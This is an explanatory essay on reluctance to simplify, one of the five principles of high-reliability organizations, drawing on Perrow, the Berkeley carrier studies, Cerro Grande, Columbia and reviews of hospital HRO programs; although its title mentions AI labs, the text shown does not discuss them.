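# Reluctance to Simplify: A Principle of High-Reliability Organizations and Its Use in AI Labs

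## High-reliability organizations and the five principles

Reluctance to simplify is the habit of resisting quick, tidy explanations of events and continuing to consider several interpretations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, two American scholars of management, made it one of five principles they drew from organizations such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, which run dangerous technology and have few serious accidents. The 2007 edition of *Managing the Unexpected* gives the example of a group of patients who seemed to have St. Louis encephalitis, a brain infection that American doctors already knew. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accepted that diagnosis, but the patients had West Nile virus, a disease that nobody was looking for and that had begun to spread.

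An anomaly is an observation that does not fit what people expected of a system. Most anomalies turn out to be harmless, but it is hard to tell which ones. Weick and Sutcliffe (2015) observe in the third edition of *Managing the Unexpected* that people tend to settle for the "first explanation" that makes them feel in control, and then take their relief as a sign that it is true. The "second explanation" takes more work, and people reach it by treating the unknown as something they can still find out about.

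### The puzzle of organizations that did not fail

The principle grew out of an argument about accidents. In 1979 more than half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, and the sociologist Charles Perrow built *Normal Accidents* (1984) around the case. As Perrow recounts in a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, four things went wrong together. Three had happened before, the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and made things worse. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had the insight that saved the rest of the core. Perrow mentions this person only in passing, but the detail fits reluctance to simplify fairly well, since the newcomer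 had not spent those two hours acting on the first explanation.

Perrow's general claim rests on two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. Perrow calls a system complex if its parts can interact in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex. An assembly line is not, because a breakdown in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a breakdown near the end. A system is tightly coupled if its steps follow a fixed order and cannot be delayed, and there is little slack or substitution, so a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it. Nuclear plants have both properties, but some systems have only one. A dam is tightly coupled but easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can usually stand in for an absent teacher.

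Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will eventually combine and defeat the safeguards. Such accidents are "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. More effort cannot eliminate them, so Perrow concluded that societies should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once. Perrow also saw a dilemma in running these systems in the meantime. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from the center, but complexity requires decisions by the operators close to the work, because only they can make sense of an odd interaction. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a single organization to do both.

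In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organizations that seemed likely to fail but had not. According to Roberts's history of the project, *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, they chose the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. (The team's 1987 article lists the utility's grid management instead of the plant.) They began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organizations felt that they faced the same challenges. The team then relied on intensive case studies because they did not yet know enough to write a useful questionnaire.

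The carriers were the most extreme case. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described a ship whose crew turned over almost completely about every forty months, and where much of the working knowledge existed only in the heads of the people aboard. Before each landing, separate teams set four engines by hand so that the arresting cables matched the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. Too heavy a setting could pull out the aircraft's tailhook, and too light a setting could let the aircraft roll off the deck. As many as a dozen people around the ship listened as colleagues repeated the settings aloud, and the experienced ones reacted almost instantly to any departure from routine. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the USS Enterprise, which required about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft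 due to a setting error. The Navy did not document errors that were corrected in time, so the record doesn't show how often the listeners had to step in.

The Berkeley team came to use the term high-reliability organization (HRO) for an organization that runs hazardous, complex technology for long periods with fewer serious accidents than expected. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Kathleen Sutcliffe, MN, PhD* (2017), an interview for a US government patient-safety site, Sutcliffe said that the researchers coined the term and that the organizations themselves would probably never have claimed it. Scholars still disagree about which organizations qualify, but Rochlin's criteria, which Roberts reprints, make the idea somewhat more specific. An HRO must stay reliable to keep operating, must also perform at a high level, and cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more output. It is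 also reluctant to learn its main task by trial and error, because it may not get another chance after the first error. It therefore needs a less harmful way to question its understanding of its own equipment than waiting for an accident.

### From the Berkeley studies to collective mindfulness

Weick joined the Berkeley researchers early on, from the University of Texas, and later worked with Sutcliffe at the University of Michigan. By the late 1990s the Berkeley work had a following among people who studied crises but had hardly reached mainstream management research, and the Stanford sociologist W. Richard Scott had asked why. Sutcliffe told PSNet that *Organizing for High Reliability*, the 1999 paper she wrote with Weick and David Obstfeld, gave the field new energy. HROs standardize a great deal, but the three concluded that the reliability of these organizations also came from managing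 fluctuations, through constant small adjustments to things that no procedure had covered. Engineers, by contrast, usually equate reliability with a lack of variation.

The 1999 paper focused on attention because people can adjust only to what they notice. It calls the shared alertness of an HRO collective mindfulness, a term unrelated to meditation. Lichtner and Westbrook, in *Collective Mindfulness and Processes of Sensemaking*, trace the idea to two sources: the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on how individuals stay open to new information, and Edwin Hutchins's studies of ship navigation teams, which treat thinking as something a group does together. This alertness consists of what people tell one another and whom they ask. Lichtner and Westbrook add that no evidence yet shows that mindful individuals directly produce a mindful organization.

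The paper divided collective mindfulness into five processes. The Field Guide's summary of the paper, *Organizing for High Reliability*, lists them as preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify interpretations, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience, and underspecification of structures. Weick and Sutcliffe carried all five into their 2001 book for managers, *Managing the Unexpected*, but the last needed a better name because it described a gap in the chain of command without specifying who should fill it. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a two-page digest adapted from the 2001 edition, calls it a willingness to organize around expertise, and the 2007 edition calls it deference to expertise.

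The second principle, "reluctance to simplify", was originally called "reluctance to simplify interpretations", which was arguably clearer. An HRO hesitates to simplify its interpretation of events, but it may still use simple tools. On the carriers that Rochlin and colleagues visited, operators of sophisticated radar systems logged their data with grease pencils.

The 2007 edition also sorted the principles by purpose. The first three help an organization anticipate trouble, and the last two help it contain trouble that occurs anyway. The 2015 edition gives each principle its own chapter and extends the argument to banking, museum curating and car manufacturing.

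### What the five principles ask of people

Weick and Sutcliffe accept that people have to simplify, because no group could work together without ignoring most of what it sees. They advise people to simplify slowly and deliberately, and to be wary when a situation feels familiar, because a superficial resemblance to a past event can hide an important difference.

The 2007 edition of *Managing the Unexpected* uses a fire as its main example. In May 2000 crews in Bandelier National Monument, New Mexico, lit a planned burn at Cerro Grande to clear 300 acres of fuel. The burn boss, the official in charge, had rated the difficulty of the job by scoring features such as slope, vegetation and weather on a scale of 1, 2 and 3 instead of the National Park Service's 1, 3 and 5. Someone had posted the wrong scale on the internet, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed. The same judgments on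 the correct scale would have rated the burn moderate to high in complexity instead of low to moderate. The higher rating called for more people on site and in reserve, and the burn boss was not qualified to direct a high-complexity burn. Nobody redid the rating on the day, most probably because no policy required it. The crew lit a small test fire first, which could have led them to correct the rating, but signs against burning are hard to see when twenty people are standing around ready to start. The planned burn escaped, destroyed 235 homes and did $1 billion of damage.

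The rating was a simplification that everyone who later relied on it took as a fact about the hillside. To question it, they would have needed evidence that did not fit, which **preoccupation with failure** provides. This is the habit of treating small errors and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) as signs of wider trouble. It depends on people admitting their mistakes, so HROs reward them for doing so. The Field Guide repeats two cases from the 1999 paper: an engineer who received champagne after admitting to a costly error, and a sailor who received a commendation after reporting a lost tool, which grounded every aircraft. The 1999 paper also drew on research by Amy Edmondson, who found in 1996 that better-led nursing units reported more errors because their nurses were more open about them. A low error count may therefore mean that people are not reporting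 errors.

In the two weeks before the Cerro Grande fire, four planned fires nearby had escaped. On the first night, the crew burned a strip as a boundary, and its inner edge was hard to put out, which suggested that the fire was more active than the plan assumed. These were weak signals, meaning early and ambiguous evidence that the current explanation may be wrong, and each got a weak response. Weick and Sutcliffe point out that such signals become easier to detect as the problem becomes harder to fix.

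Noticing problems is not enough, though, because an organization can collect reports diligently and still attribute each one to a familiar cause. Near misses are especially easy to misread. One person may see a danger that happened to look like safety, while another sees proof that the safeguards work. The second explanation is simpler and leads to no changes.

**Sensitivity to operations** means close attention to how people are actually doing the work at the moment, regardless of the plan or design. **Commitment to resilience** is the capacity to contain errors and recover from them, on the assumption that some will always get through.

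**Deference to expertise** means letting whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. Rochlin and colleagues found that even the lowest-ranked sailor on a carrier's deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations immediately, without asking a superior, if circumstances required it. A sailor who was wrong might face a review but no penalty, and one who was right was often publicly congratulated. The same ship ran on ordinary hierarchy in routine periods. This is at least a partial answer to Perrow's dilemma, since an organization that cannot be centralized and decentralized at the same time may still be able to switch between the two. Cerro Grande never made that switch. The burn boss, down to six people at three in the morning, asked the regional dispatcher for a fresh crew of twenty. The dispatcher said the request would have to wait for a supervisor,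 who came in at seven.

Rank also determines which explanation an organization acts on, as the 2015 edition's account of Washington Mutual shows. The American savings bank had moved heavily into subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers who do not qualify for ordinary terms, before regulators seized it in September 2008. In 2003 its compliance department sampled 270 loans from its subprime lender and judged 40 percent of them unacceptable because of a critical error. A market researcher later filmed 80 hours of interviews with high-risk borrowers, many of whom had no idea how their loans worked. The chief risk officer, James Vanasek, had an explanation that fitted the evidence and warned the executive committee in writing against taking on more risk. The warning was ignored, and Vanasek resigned. His successor, Ron Cathcart, was forthright about the bank's losses and was shut out of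 board meetings. Meanwhile, managers kept treating all borrowers as much alike. Weick and Sutcliffe concede that readers may find the analysis too easy, and it is easy because the outcome is known. The case cannot show that the five principles would have saved the bank, but it does show why one of them is of little use alone. The bank had both the reports and a rival reading of them, but the people who held that reading had no say in what it did.

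People can also defer too much to an expert. Paul Gleason, who took over as burn boss on the second morning at Cerro Grande, was a legend among wildland firefighters. The 2007 edition of *Managing the Unexpected* raises the possibility, which it calls remote, that others on the fire became less watchful because they assumed Gleason would notice any problem. Gleason knew his own limits, but a crew that stops trusting its own impressions is again relying on a single explanation, even if that explanation comes from the best expert.

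## How an organization keeps several explanations open

An organization usually settles on one explanation gradually, through steps that look like ordinary work. Someone notices an anomaly and gives it a label, such as "known issue" or "maintenance". The label determines how urgent the anomaly seems and who hears about it. People then interpret new evidence with the label in mind.

Each step can go wrong. People may miss the anomaly because they trust a record more than the equipment. In Coutu's *Sense and Reliability*, a 2003 interview, Weick describes nuclear plant workers who have to shut down an air supply system. Instead of relying on the blueprints, they check the whole system for valves and pipes that someone may have added since. The label may leave out what distinguishes the anomaly from past events. An anomaly labeled routine may also go to people who handle routine repairs, or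 to nobody. Staff in Ford's recall office in the 1970s knew that the Pinto sometimes caught fire in low-speed rear-end collisions, but saw no need for a recall because they could not find a "traceable cause".

*FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), a study for the US Army, calls the story that people use to account for evidence a "frame". The frame also affects which evidence people consider and how they interpret it. Someone who meets a fact that does not fit can question the frame, or preserve it by finding a reason why the fact does not matter. Preserving it is often right, since most anomalies are harmless. But people can do this several times in a row, each time for a sensible reason, without noticing how many facts they have dismissed.

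### The loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During the launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and breached the heat protection on the front edge of the left wing, according to the official summary that Spaceflight Now reproduced. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) uses e-mails, logs and meeting transcripts to reconstruct what NASA did between the launch and the breakup.

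NASA called a problem "in-family" if the agency had already experienced, analyzed and understood it, and "out-of-family" if it was new or outside the expected range. Foam loss should have been hard to call in-family, because the shuttle's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam and NASA was still unsure why it came off. But foam came off on most flights, and the shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their heat-resistant tiles, which technicians repaired. After enough safe landings, people treated a problem they had experienced as one they understood. The sociologist Diane Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that anomalies turned up on every shuttle mission, so foam did not stand out as a danger signal, and neither had the eroded rubber seals that led to the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

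Some earlier flights had pointed to damage worse than dents. In 1988 debris knocked a tile off Atlantis, and the commander later said the heat might have burned through if a thick aluminum plate had not happened to be underneath. In 1992 Atlantis came back with two gouges in a panel on the front edge of its wing, and NASA closed the case as "unexplained" but "most likely orbital debris". In October 2002 foam hit a booster rocket after coming off the same part of the tank that later shed foam onto Columbia. Managers had classed every earlier loss they knew of from that spot as an in-flight anomaly, which someone had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time they assigned an "action" instead, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia's flight. In the synopsis of its report, the board faulted managers for missing weak signals, but in the main text it called the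 1988 and 2002 strikes strong signals.

Photo analysts spotted the foam strike on Columbia the day after launch. None of their cameras had a clear view of the impact, so they asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, correctly classed the strike as out-of-family. NASA's procedures then required the engineers who studied it to become a "Tiger Team", with defined responsibilities and managers in charge. Instead they became a "Debris Assessment Team", which no manager directed. By January 20 someone had compared the foam, in a log entry, with the piece lost in October. That piece was similar in size but had hit a booster rather than a wing. Two days later a NASA safety manager reported hearing that the Columbia strike was in-family.

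The engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. Tests had validated it for pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam measured about 1,200. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted the result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces, and because it ignored a tough layer at the bottom of each tile. For the reinforced carbon-carbon panels along the front edge of the wing, they used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at angles above 15 degrees, and in one scenario the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that a panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice. Some were uneasy about this, but the team did no further analysis of the panels.

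The explanation they had not tested, a broken panel, was correct. After the accident, board member Scott Hubbard oversaw foam-strike tests in San Antonio. He summed up the cause as "the foam did it", according to the Space.com article *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

Pictures of the wing could have tested that explanation during the flight, and engineers and managers asked for them three times. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, but did not ask the engineers who were analyzing the strike. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. The engineers then learned that they had to show a "mandatory need", which they could not do without the pictures. On January 24 Ham asked whether the damage was only a "turnaround issue", meaning tile repairs between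 flights, and Don McCormack, who was reporting the engineers' results, said it was. The minutes of that meeting do not mention the strike. Managers also regarded Calvin Schomburg as an expert on heat protection and relied on his view that a few tiles would be damaged. His expertise did not cover the carbon panels, and nobody asked whether it did.

However, the managers had the alternative explanation in writing. On January 22 Ham asked by e-mail whether foam was too light to cause dangerous damage in any case. Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration, answered "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the most critical areas. NASA also had a way to test this explanation, but nobody with authority over the flight was required to do so.

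*Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning* (Dunbar and Garud, 2009) puts less blame on individual managers. Some people at NASA judged the strike by its effect on safety and others by its effect on the launch schedule, so the agency could not settle what it meant and did nothing. The paper also warns that an accident makes the original problem look clearer than it was. This is a fair caution about the board's account, because the board knew which of many anomalies had mattered. But the engineers who asked for pictures did so without hindsight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) also warns investigators against simplifying. If they name only a technical flaw and a person who made a mistake, people will fix the flaw, replace or retrain the person, and believe they have solved the problem.

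### Requisite variety

Weick and Sutcliffe's theoretical argument for keeping several explanations rests on requisite variety, a principle of the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. It holds that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that demand different ones. Suppose a plant can have twelve faults, each needing a different response, and the operators sort them under three labels with one response each. At most three faults can get the right response, so if all twelve are equally common, the operators are wrong at least 75 percent of the time. As long as each label leads to only one response, they need both more labels and more responses to handle more than three faults correctly.

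Coarse labels can survive for a long time, though, because faults are seldom equally common. If three of the twelve faults account for 95 percent of events, and the operators handle those three correctly, their record will seem to prove that three labels are enough. NASA had a similar record. In the briefing that cleared the flight before Columbia's last, it noted that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights.

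Ashby's law applies to organizations only by analogy. The law concerns a controller with a definite set of disturbances and responses, but nobody can list every fault in a shuttle, and people can invent new responses. An organization therefore cannot use the law to work out how many labels it needs.

People may overlook problems that they don't know how to handle. Weick told Coutu about pediatricians and radiologists in Boulder, Colorado, who would not consider that parents might be hurting their children, because the doctors did not know what they would do next. They began to recognize child abuse in the 1960s, after social workers joined their teams and offered protective services. This is only an anecdote, but Columbia fits it fairly well. Ham and Schomburg both believed that nothing could be done about serious damage, and Ham concluded that the strike was "not really a factor during the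 flight". The board later described a rescue and repair scenario that might have brought the crew home.

### Practices that add variety

Psych Safety, which publishes the Field Guide, connects reluctance to simplify with "conceptual slack" in its summary of the 1999 paper, meaning that people in one organization analyze the same events in different ways. One simple way to produce this slack is to split a broad category into subcategories. If NASA had separated tile damage from panel damage, managers might have noticed that their expert knew about only one of them. *Managing the Unexpected* quotes a similar warning against redefining counterterrorism as a defense against "catastrophic" attacks, because most terrorism the United States is likely to face does not fit that label. But a new subcategory helps only if it leads to a different action. NASA distinguished an "accepted risk" from a problem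 that was "not a safety-of-flight issue", but the shuttle flew in either case.

Observers from different backgrounds notice different things, as the social workers did in Boulder. Weick says newcomers catch a lot that old-timers miss, but tend to keep quiet because they do not want to look stupid. Job rotation may avoid this problem, since people who have moved from another department see the work afresh and already have some standing. For similar reasons, Weick trusts executives who have worked in several industries. However, moving work between people can leave it with someone less experienced. Boeing had just transferred responsibility for Crater from California to Houston, and the engineer who ran it for Columbia had used it only twice before and did not consult the more experienced team.

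*Organizing for Reliable Work* also recommends adversarial reviews, in which some people have the job of arguing against the favored explanation. Without these reviews, people with doubts have to speak up unprompted. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told the board that they expected ridicule if they raised contrary views, and at the January 24 meeting nobody asked for minority opinions or asked a technical question.

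People at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant remind themselves that they have not yet experienced every way the plant could fail, nor deduced every way. The first reminder weakens arguments from a good record, such as NASA's 112 flights, and the second weakens arguments from analysis. For example, nobody had tested NASA's Crater model on large debris, because engineers did not believe such debris could hit the shuttle. The reminders take almost no effort, but they give no guidance on where to look.

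### Anticipatory thinking and fixation

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, has studied the same problem in individuals. In *Challenges for Engaging in Anticipatory Thinking*, a set of slides for the US National Academies, Klein (2018) defines anticipatory thinking as preparing for threats and opportunities rather than predicting what will happen. People who think this way pay attention to dangerous events even when others are more likely.

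Futures Garden's *Anticipatory Thinking* summarizes a 2007 paper in which Klein, David Snowden and Chew Lock Pin describe how experts think ahead. They match patterns, as when a firefighter senses that a building may collapse because the smoke looks different from the smoke in similar fires. They track trajectories by watching the direction and speed of change instead of guessing at an endpoint. They also work out how events connect, like a chess player who follows several lines of play without committing to any of them.

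During Columbia's flight, the engineers Carlisle Campbell and Robert Daugherty discussed how heat entering near the landing gear could leave the shuttle with two flat tires. Daugherty simulated such a landing, though the mission managers had not asked him to. The crew could survive it, but it would be very serious. The engineers did not consider that the shuttle might break up, as it later did, and their concerns never reached the mission managers. Daugherty also sent the encouraging results to more people than he sent the alarming ones.

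A superficial match can mislead experts too. People then fixate on their initial belief, explain anomalies away and avoid testing it. Klein adds in his slides that the more surprising an insight is, the more strongly people resist it, partly because they fear losing credibility if they are wrong. He recommends curiosity about anomalies, and some evidence suggests that experts have more of it. Sieck and colleagues asked experienced and novice Army officers to interpret reports from realistic scenarios, and the experienced officers were much more likely to ask good questions about evidence that did not fit. The samples were small, with twelve officers in the first year.

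Klein's slides also list "misguided" ways to improve anticipatory thinking, including rigorous review and listing all assumptions. This seems to contradict Weick and Sutcliffe, who trust review. The slides do not explain the list, but it also includes reducing mistakes and trying to increase insights, so Klein probably does not mean that every item is useless. He more likely means that a review checks the explanations people have already proposed, and may discourage them from proposing a strange one. For example, the review that cleared the flight before Columbia was the shuttle program's most rigorous. Officials there sharply criticized the claim that foam had never been a safety issue, then changed the wording to "accepted risk" and approved the launch.

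This criticism would mostly not apply to an adversarial review if the reviewers had to build a rival explanation and propose a test of it. Klein's doubt about listing assumptions is harder to accept, at least for Columbia. The engineers' assumptions never reached the mission managers in full, and a list might have shown the managers that the case for the carbon panels rested mostly on judgment. An organization can schedule a review, but it cannot order people to have a questioning attitude, as Soule points out in *HRO 9p Collision at Sea*.

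### When to stop

Ralph Soule, who writes about reliability in the US Navy, raises a practical objection to the principle. Every organization has to simplify, so leaders need a way to decide what to simplify and when to stop looking for other explanations. Soule advises them to work backward from the outcomes they value most. Before entering port, for instance, a Navy crew adds watchstanders and special procedures, accepting extra complexity for a riskier part of the voyage. Soule treats a general method for making such choices as outside the scope of his article.

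*Organizing for Reliable Work* reports that, for Weick and Sutcliffe, the crucial issue is whether a simplified diagnosis forces people to ignore key sources of unexpected trouble. This is the right question, but it doesn't help people much when they are making the diagnosis, because they would have little need for the principle if they already knew what those sources were.

Weick gave Coutu a better answer. People in a crisis should act on one plausible interpretation, and the consequences will rule out some of the others. Those who try to think everything through first will fall behind, because the situation keeps changing. His example is a platoon of Hungarian soldiers who got lost in the Alps and found their way out with a map that turned out to show the Pyrenees. This is weak evidence, because a platoon that died following the wrong map could not have reported it. Sieck and colleagues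 found almost the opposite, that expert officers tried to understand a situation clearly before they considered what to do. But those officers were working through scenarios in interviews, where waiting did no harm.

Acting is also a poor way to choose between explanations if the action may be fatal. Columbia's return to Earth settled the question about the foam, but the crew died. An HRO needs reversible actions that provide information, such as taking a picture.

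Weick and Sutcliffe's reply is therefore incomplete. A rough rule that extends it is to keep a rival explanation open as long as it would lead people to act differently and a test would cost less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If an explanation has a 1 percent chance of being true, and knowing in time would avert a loss of $100 million, a conclusive test is worth up to $1 million. The probability estimate may be unreliable, because people who have settled on one explanation are poor judges of its rivals. Before Columbia flew, NASA's safety office put the chance of losing foam from that part of the tank at 1 percent. The board counted seven losses in the 72 flights with usable images, or about 10 percent.

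## Whether the principles make organizations safer

Accident reports alone cannot show that reluctance to simplify makes organizations safer. Investigators reconstructed Columbia's last flight because it ended in disaster, but nobody reconstructs flights on which looking for a second explanation would have wasted time. Three claims need separate evidence: that groups lose warnings their members have noticed, that organizations do less harm after adopting all five principles, and that reluctance to simplify has an effect separate from the other four.

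### Warnings that a group loses

*Enhanced Reasoning Techniques to Achieve Cognitive Precision* (Snowden, Klein and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment that Singapore's Ministry of Defence ran with Klein Associates and Cognitive Edge, the two firms that supplied the methods being tested. Seven teams, made up of 34 military and homeland security staff, worked for about three hours on scenarios designed to mislead them. The military teams did a staff-college planning exercise that many of them already knew, changed so that the enemy attacked in an unusual way. The homeland security teams had to use a stream of reports, some of them wrong or irrelevant, to work out where, when and how terrorists would strike.

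Three times during the exercise, participants individually wrote down what they found noteworthy. According to these notes, typically half of a team had noticed the weak signals early, and one person had worked out the enemy's intent by the end of the first session. In their group discussions, however, the teams either considered the signals and dismissed them or never mentioned them. Participants wrote the early notes before they knew how the scenario would end, so hindsight cannot explain what they had noticed. On this point the exercise is better evidence than an accident report, although it included only seven teams.

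The researchers also tried several ways of recovering the lost warnings. In one, Marvin Cohen's Crystal Ball exercise, a facilitator tells a team that its information is right but its assessment is wrong, and the team has to find another assessment that fits the same information. People are often reluctant to criticize a colleague's idea, and the exercise spares them from having to go first. Teams that did it came much closer to what was really happening. For example, they noticed that the critical date in the homeland security scenario was Singapore's National Day.

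In Ritualised Dissent, a spokesperson presents a plan to another team that has worked on the same problem, then turns around and listens in silence while its members attack the plan. Since the rules forbid a reply, the spokesperson has no reason to prepare one while listening. The critics often notice flaws in their own plan as they speak. They are also harder to dismiss than an ordinary devil's advocate because they have done the same work.

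The results were mixed. After Ritualised Dissent, two teams revised their plans to allow for surprises, began to question data from their superiors, and came fairly close to predicting the outcome. Another team heard criticism from a panel of senior outside experts, decided that the panel had confirmed its plan, and used none of the criticism. A better explanation was available both from the panel and from one of the team's own members, who had come close to predicting the outcome.

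The researchers also interrupted the teams to ask each member about the goal, the threat and what would happen next. They used the answers to measure "calibration", or roughly how well the members shared an understanding of the situation. Calibration rose by an average of 10 percent in five teams and fell in two. The measure is awkward for this purpose because a team can improve its score by losing a useful disagreement. Snowden and colleagues recognize the problem and say that the challenge is to raise the scores without reducing the diversity of views.

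The experiment was a pilot, and the firms behind the methods helped run it and observe the teams. More clues arrived during each exercise, so some teams might have improved without help. A more serious limit is that the first assessment was wrong by design, so a facilitator who told a team it was mistaken was always right. In ordinary work the first explanation is usually correct, and the experiment cannot show how often a Crystal Ball exercise would lead people to abandon it. Snowden and colleagues mention false alarms as the opposite danger but did not measure them.

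### Hospitals that adopted all five principles

Most of the evidence on the principles taken together comes from American hospitals. In 2019 the US Department of Veterans Affairs' Evidence Synthesis Program reviewed results from health systems that had adopted them. The four most comprehensive programs all reported fewer serious safety events, in which a departure from good practice seriously harms a patient. The Ohio Children's Hospital Association reported a fall of 55 percent after two years and Nationwide Children's Hospital 83 percent. Cincinnati Children's reported a fall of 67 percent after four years, and Genesis Health System reported that it had reached zero after nine.

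These effects are large, but the reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low. None of the studies had a control group over the same period, so harm might have fallen anyway. Some hospitals were introducing electronic medical records at the time, which could also have made patients safer. All four programs hired the same consulting firm. Nationwide increased its quality-improvement staff from 8 to 33 and its budget from $690,000 to $3.3 million, and a hospital that does this may become safer whichever principles it follows. The reviewers thought longer programs had larger effects, but a background trend would produce the same pattern, and Nationwide improved more in two years than Cincinnati did in four.

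The Cincinnati results also pose a problem for the theory. Serious events fell by two-thirds, but in staff surveys openness of communication declined and the response to errors became no less punitive. If the program worked by making people more willing to voice doubts, both should have improved. The survey may have been a poor measure, or the program may have worked some other way, for example through checklists. No study in the review tested how the programs produced their effects.

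*Examining the impact of implementing high-reliability organization principles on patient safety outcomes* (Fricke, Galligan and colleagues, 2025), a newer review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), added little evidence. It found one study of a single hospital and one review, which was an update of the VA's, so the 2019 and 2025 reviews rest largely on the same studies and should not count as independent confirmation. The agency's summary, reprinted in the New York State Dental Association's *EHC Issues Report on Patient Safety Practices* (2025), concludes that programs lasting at least two years may improve safety but that the evidence is weak. Every expert who voted on the principles chose "not enough evidence to rate". The panel also worried that hospitals with disappointing results might not have published them.

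Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, reach a more favorable conclusion. They found 11 qualifying studies among 3,305 records and conclude that the principles are associated with fewer harmful events and better staff attitudes. But they did not assess the quality of the studies, and the results for serious harm are less encouraging than their conclusion suggests. In one of the stronger results, serious safety events at 32 children's hospitals that trained together fell from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days over three years, but this study also had no control group.

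The only hospital in the AHRQ review was the Truman VA Medical Center in Missouri, whose three-year program, from 2016 to 2018, is described in *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022). The rate of events that could have caused serious harm, but didn't, fell from 103.9 to 41.9 per 10,000 patients, while the rate of events that did cause serious harm showed no significant change. In their discussion, Morales and colleagues list Truman among the places where serious safety events fell, which contradicts their own table. According to the AHRQ summary, some of Truman's improvements reversed after the program ended.

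Only one of the 11 studies compared facilities that had adopted the principles with others that had not. The VA started its own program at 18 facilities in 2019, 54 more in 2020 and 67 more in 2021. In *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework*, Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues (2024) compared changes at the first 18 with changes at the other 121. The first group improved more on survey questions about openness over errors, by 4.95 points against 3.25, and its staff reported more safety events. Deaths and permanent injuries did not differ significantly between the groups. Less serious harm rose slightly in the first group and fell in the other.

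This is the best-designed of the hospital studies, but it doesn't show that the program failed. Serious events are rare, so a real effect could be hard to detect, and most of the comparison facilities soon began the program themselves. However, the VA had chosen the first 18 facilities partly because they already had good safety records and committed leaders, which should have helped them.

Morales and colleagues attribute the rise in less serious harm to better reporting, which is plausible given Edmondson's nursing research. But they also treat the fall in reported near misses at Truman as a gain in safety. Both readings may be correct, but reports cannot test a program if a rise and a fall both count in its favor. The evidence of a benefit is weakest for deaths and permanent injuries, which are harder to overlook.

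Studies that compare hospitals or nurses at one point in time avoid the problem of background trends but have other problems. Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, scored 25 children's hospitals on how far they had adopted high-reliability practices. The overall score was not significantly associated with serious harm (odds ratio 0.91, 95 percent confidence interval 0.78 to 1.05). An odds ratio below 1 means less harm at higher scores. The part of the score that measured safety culture was associated with less harm, with an odds ratio of 0.63, but this may be due to chance because the researchers tested several parts in a small sample. The overall result is also consistent with a modest benefit.

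Timothy Vogus, a management scholar at Vanderbilt University, and Dawn Iacobucci studied 1,685 nurses in research that Morales and colleagues include. Where nurses reported more of the work practices meant to support reliability, medication errors (a coefficient of −0.11) and patient falls (−0.39) were less frequent. Good units tend to report more of their errors, which would hide a benefit, so the result for errors is somewhat more persuasive than it looks. But well-run units may also have more staff or easier patients, and the study measured supporting practices rather than the five principles.

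Vogus and two co-authors wrote for AHRQ in 2025 that evidence for the principles continues to grow, but that it is still unclear how to achieve high reliability consistently. The growing evidence is mainly about attitudes and reporting. Programs fairly often change what staff say about safety and how much they report, but it is still uncertain whether they prevent deaths and permanent injuries.

### The effect of reluctance to simplify alone

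None of these studies isolates reluctance to simplify from the other four principles. The hospital programs combined leadership training, peer coaching, safety meetings, better incident tracking and other measures, and the VA Evidence Synthesis Program could not tell which parts mattered. Some parts have little to do with interpreting events; a surgical checklist may prevent harm without anyone considering a second explanation for a problem.

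The most relevant hospital study in the VA review was of Children's National Medical Center, which tried to improve how it investigated the causes of incidents. The investigations became more reliable by the hospital's own scoring and took four fewer days. But the hospital made 13 changes at once, and the study did not show that patients were safer. In another study, 18 nursing teachers said after HRO training that they had begun to look for the cause of a problem instead of just fixing it. This is the change that Weick and Sutcliffe want, but the evidence for it is the teachers' own reports.

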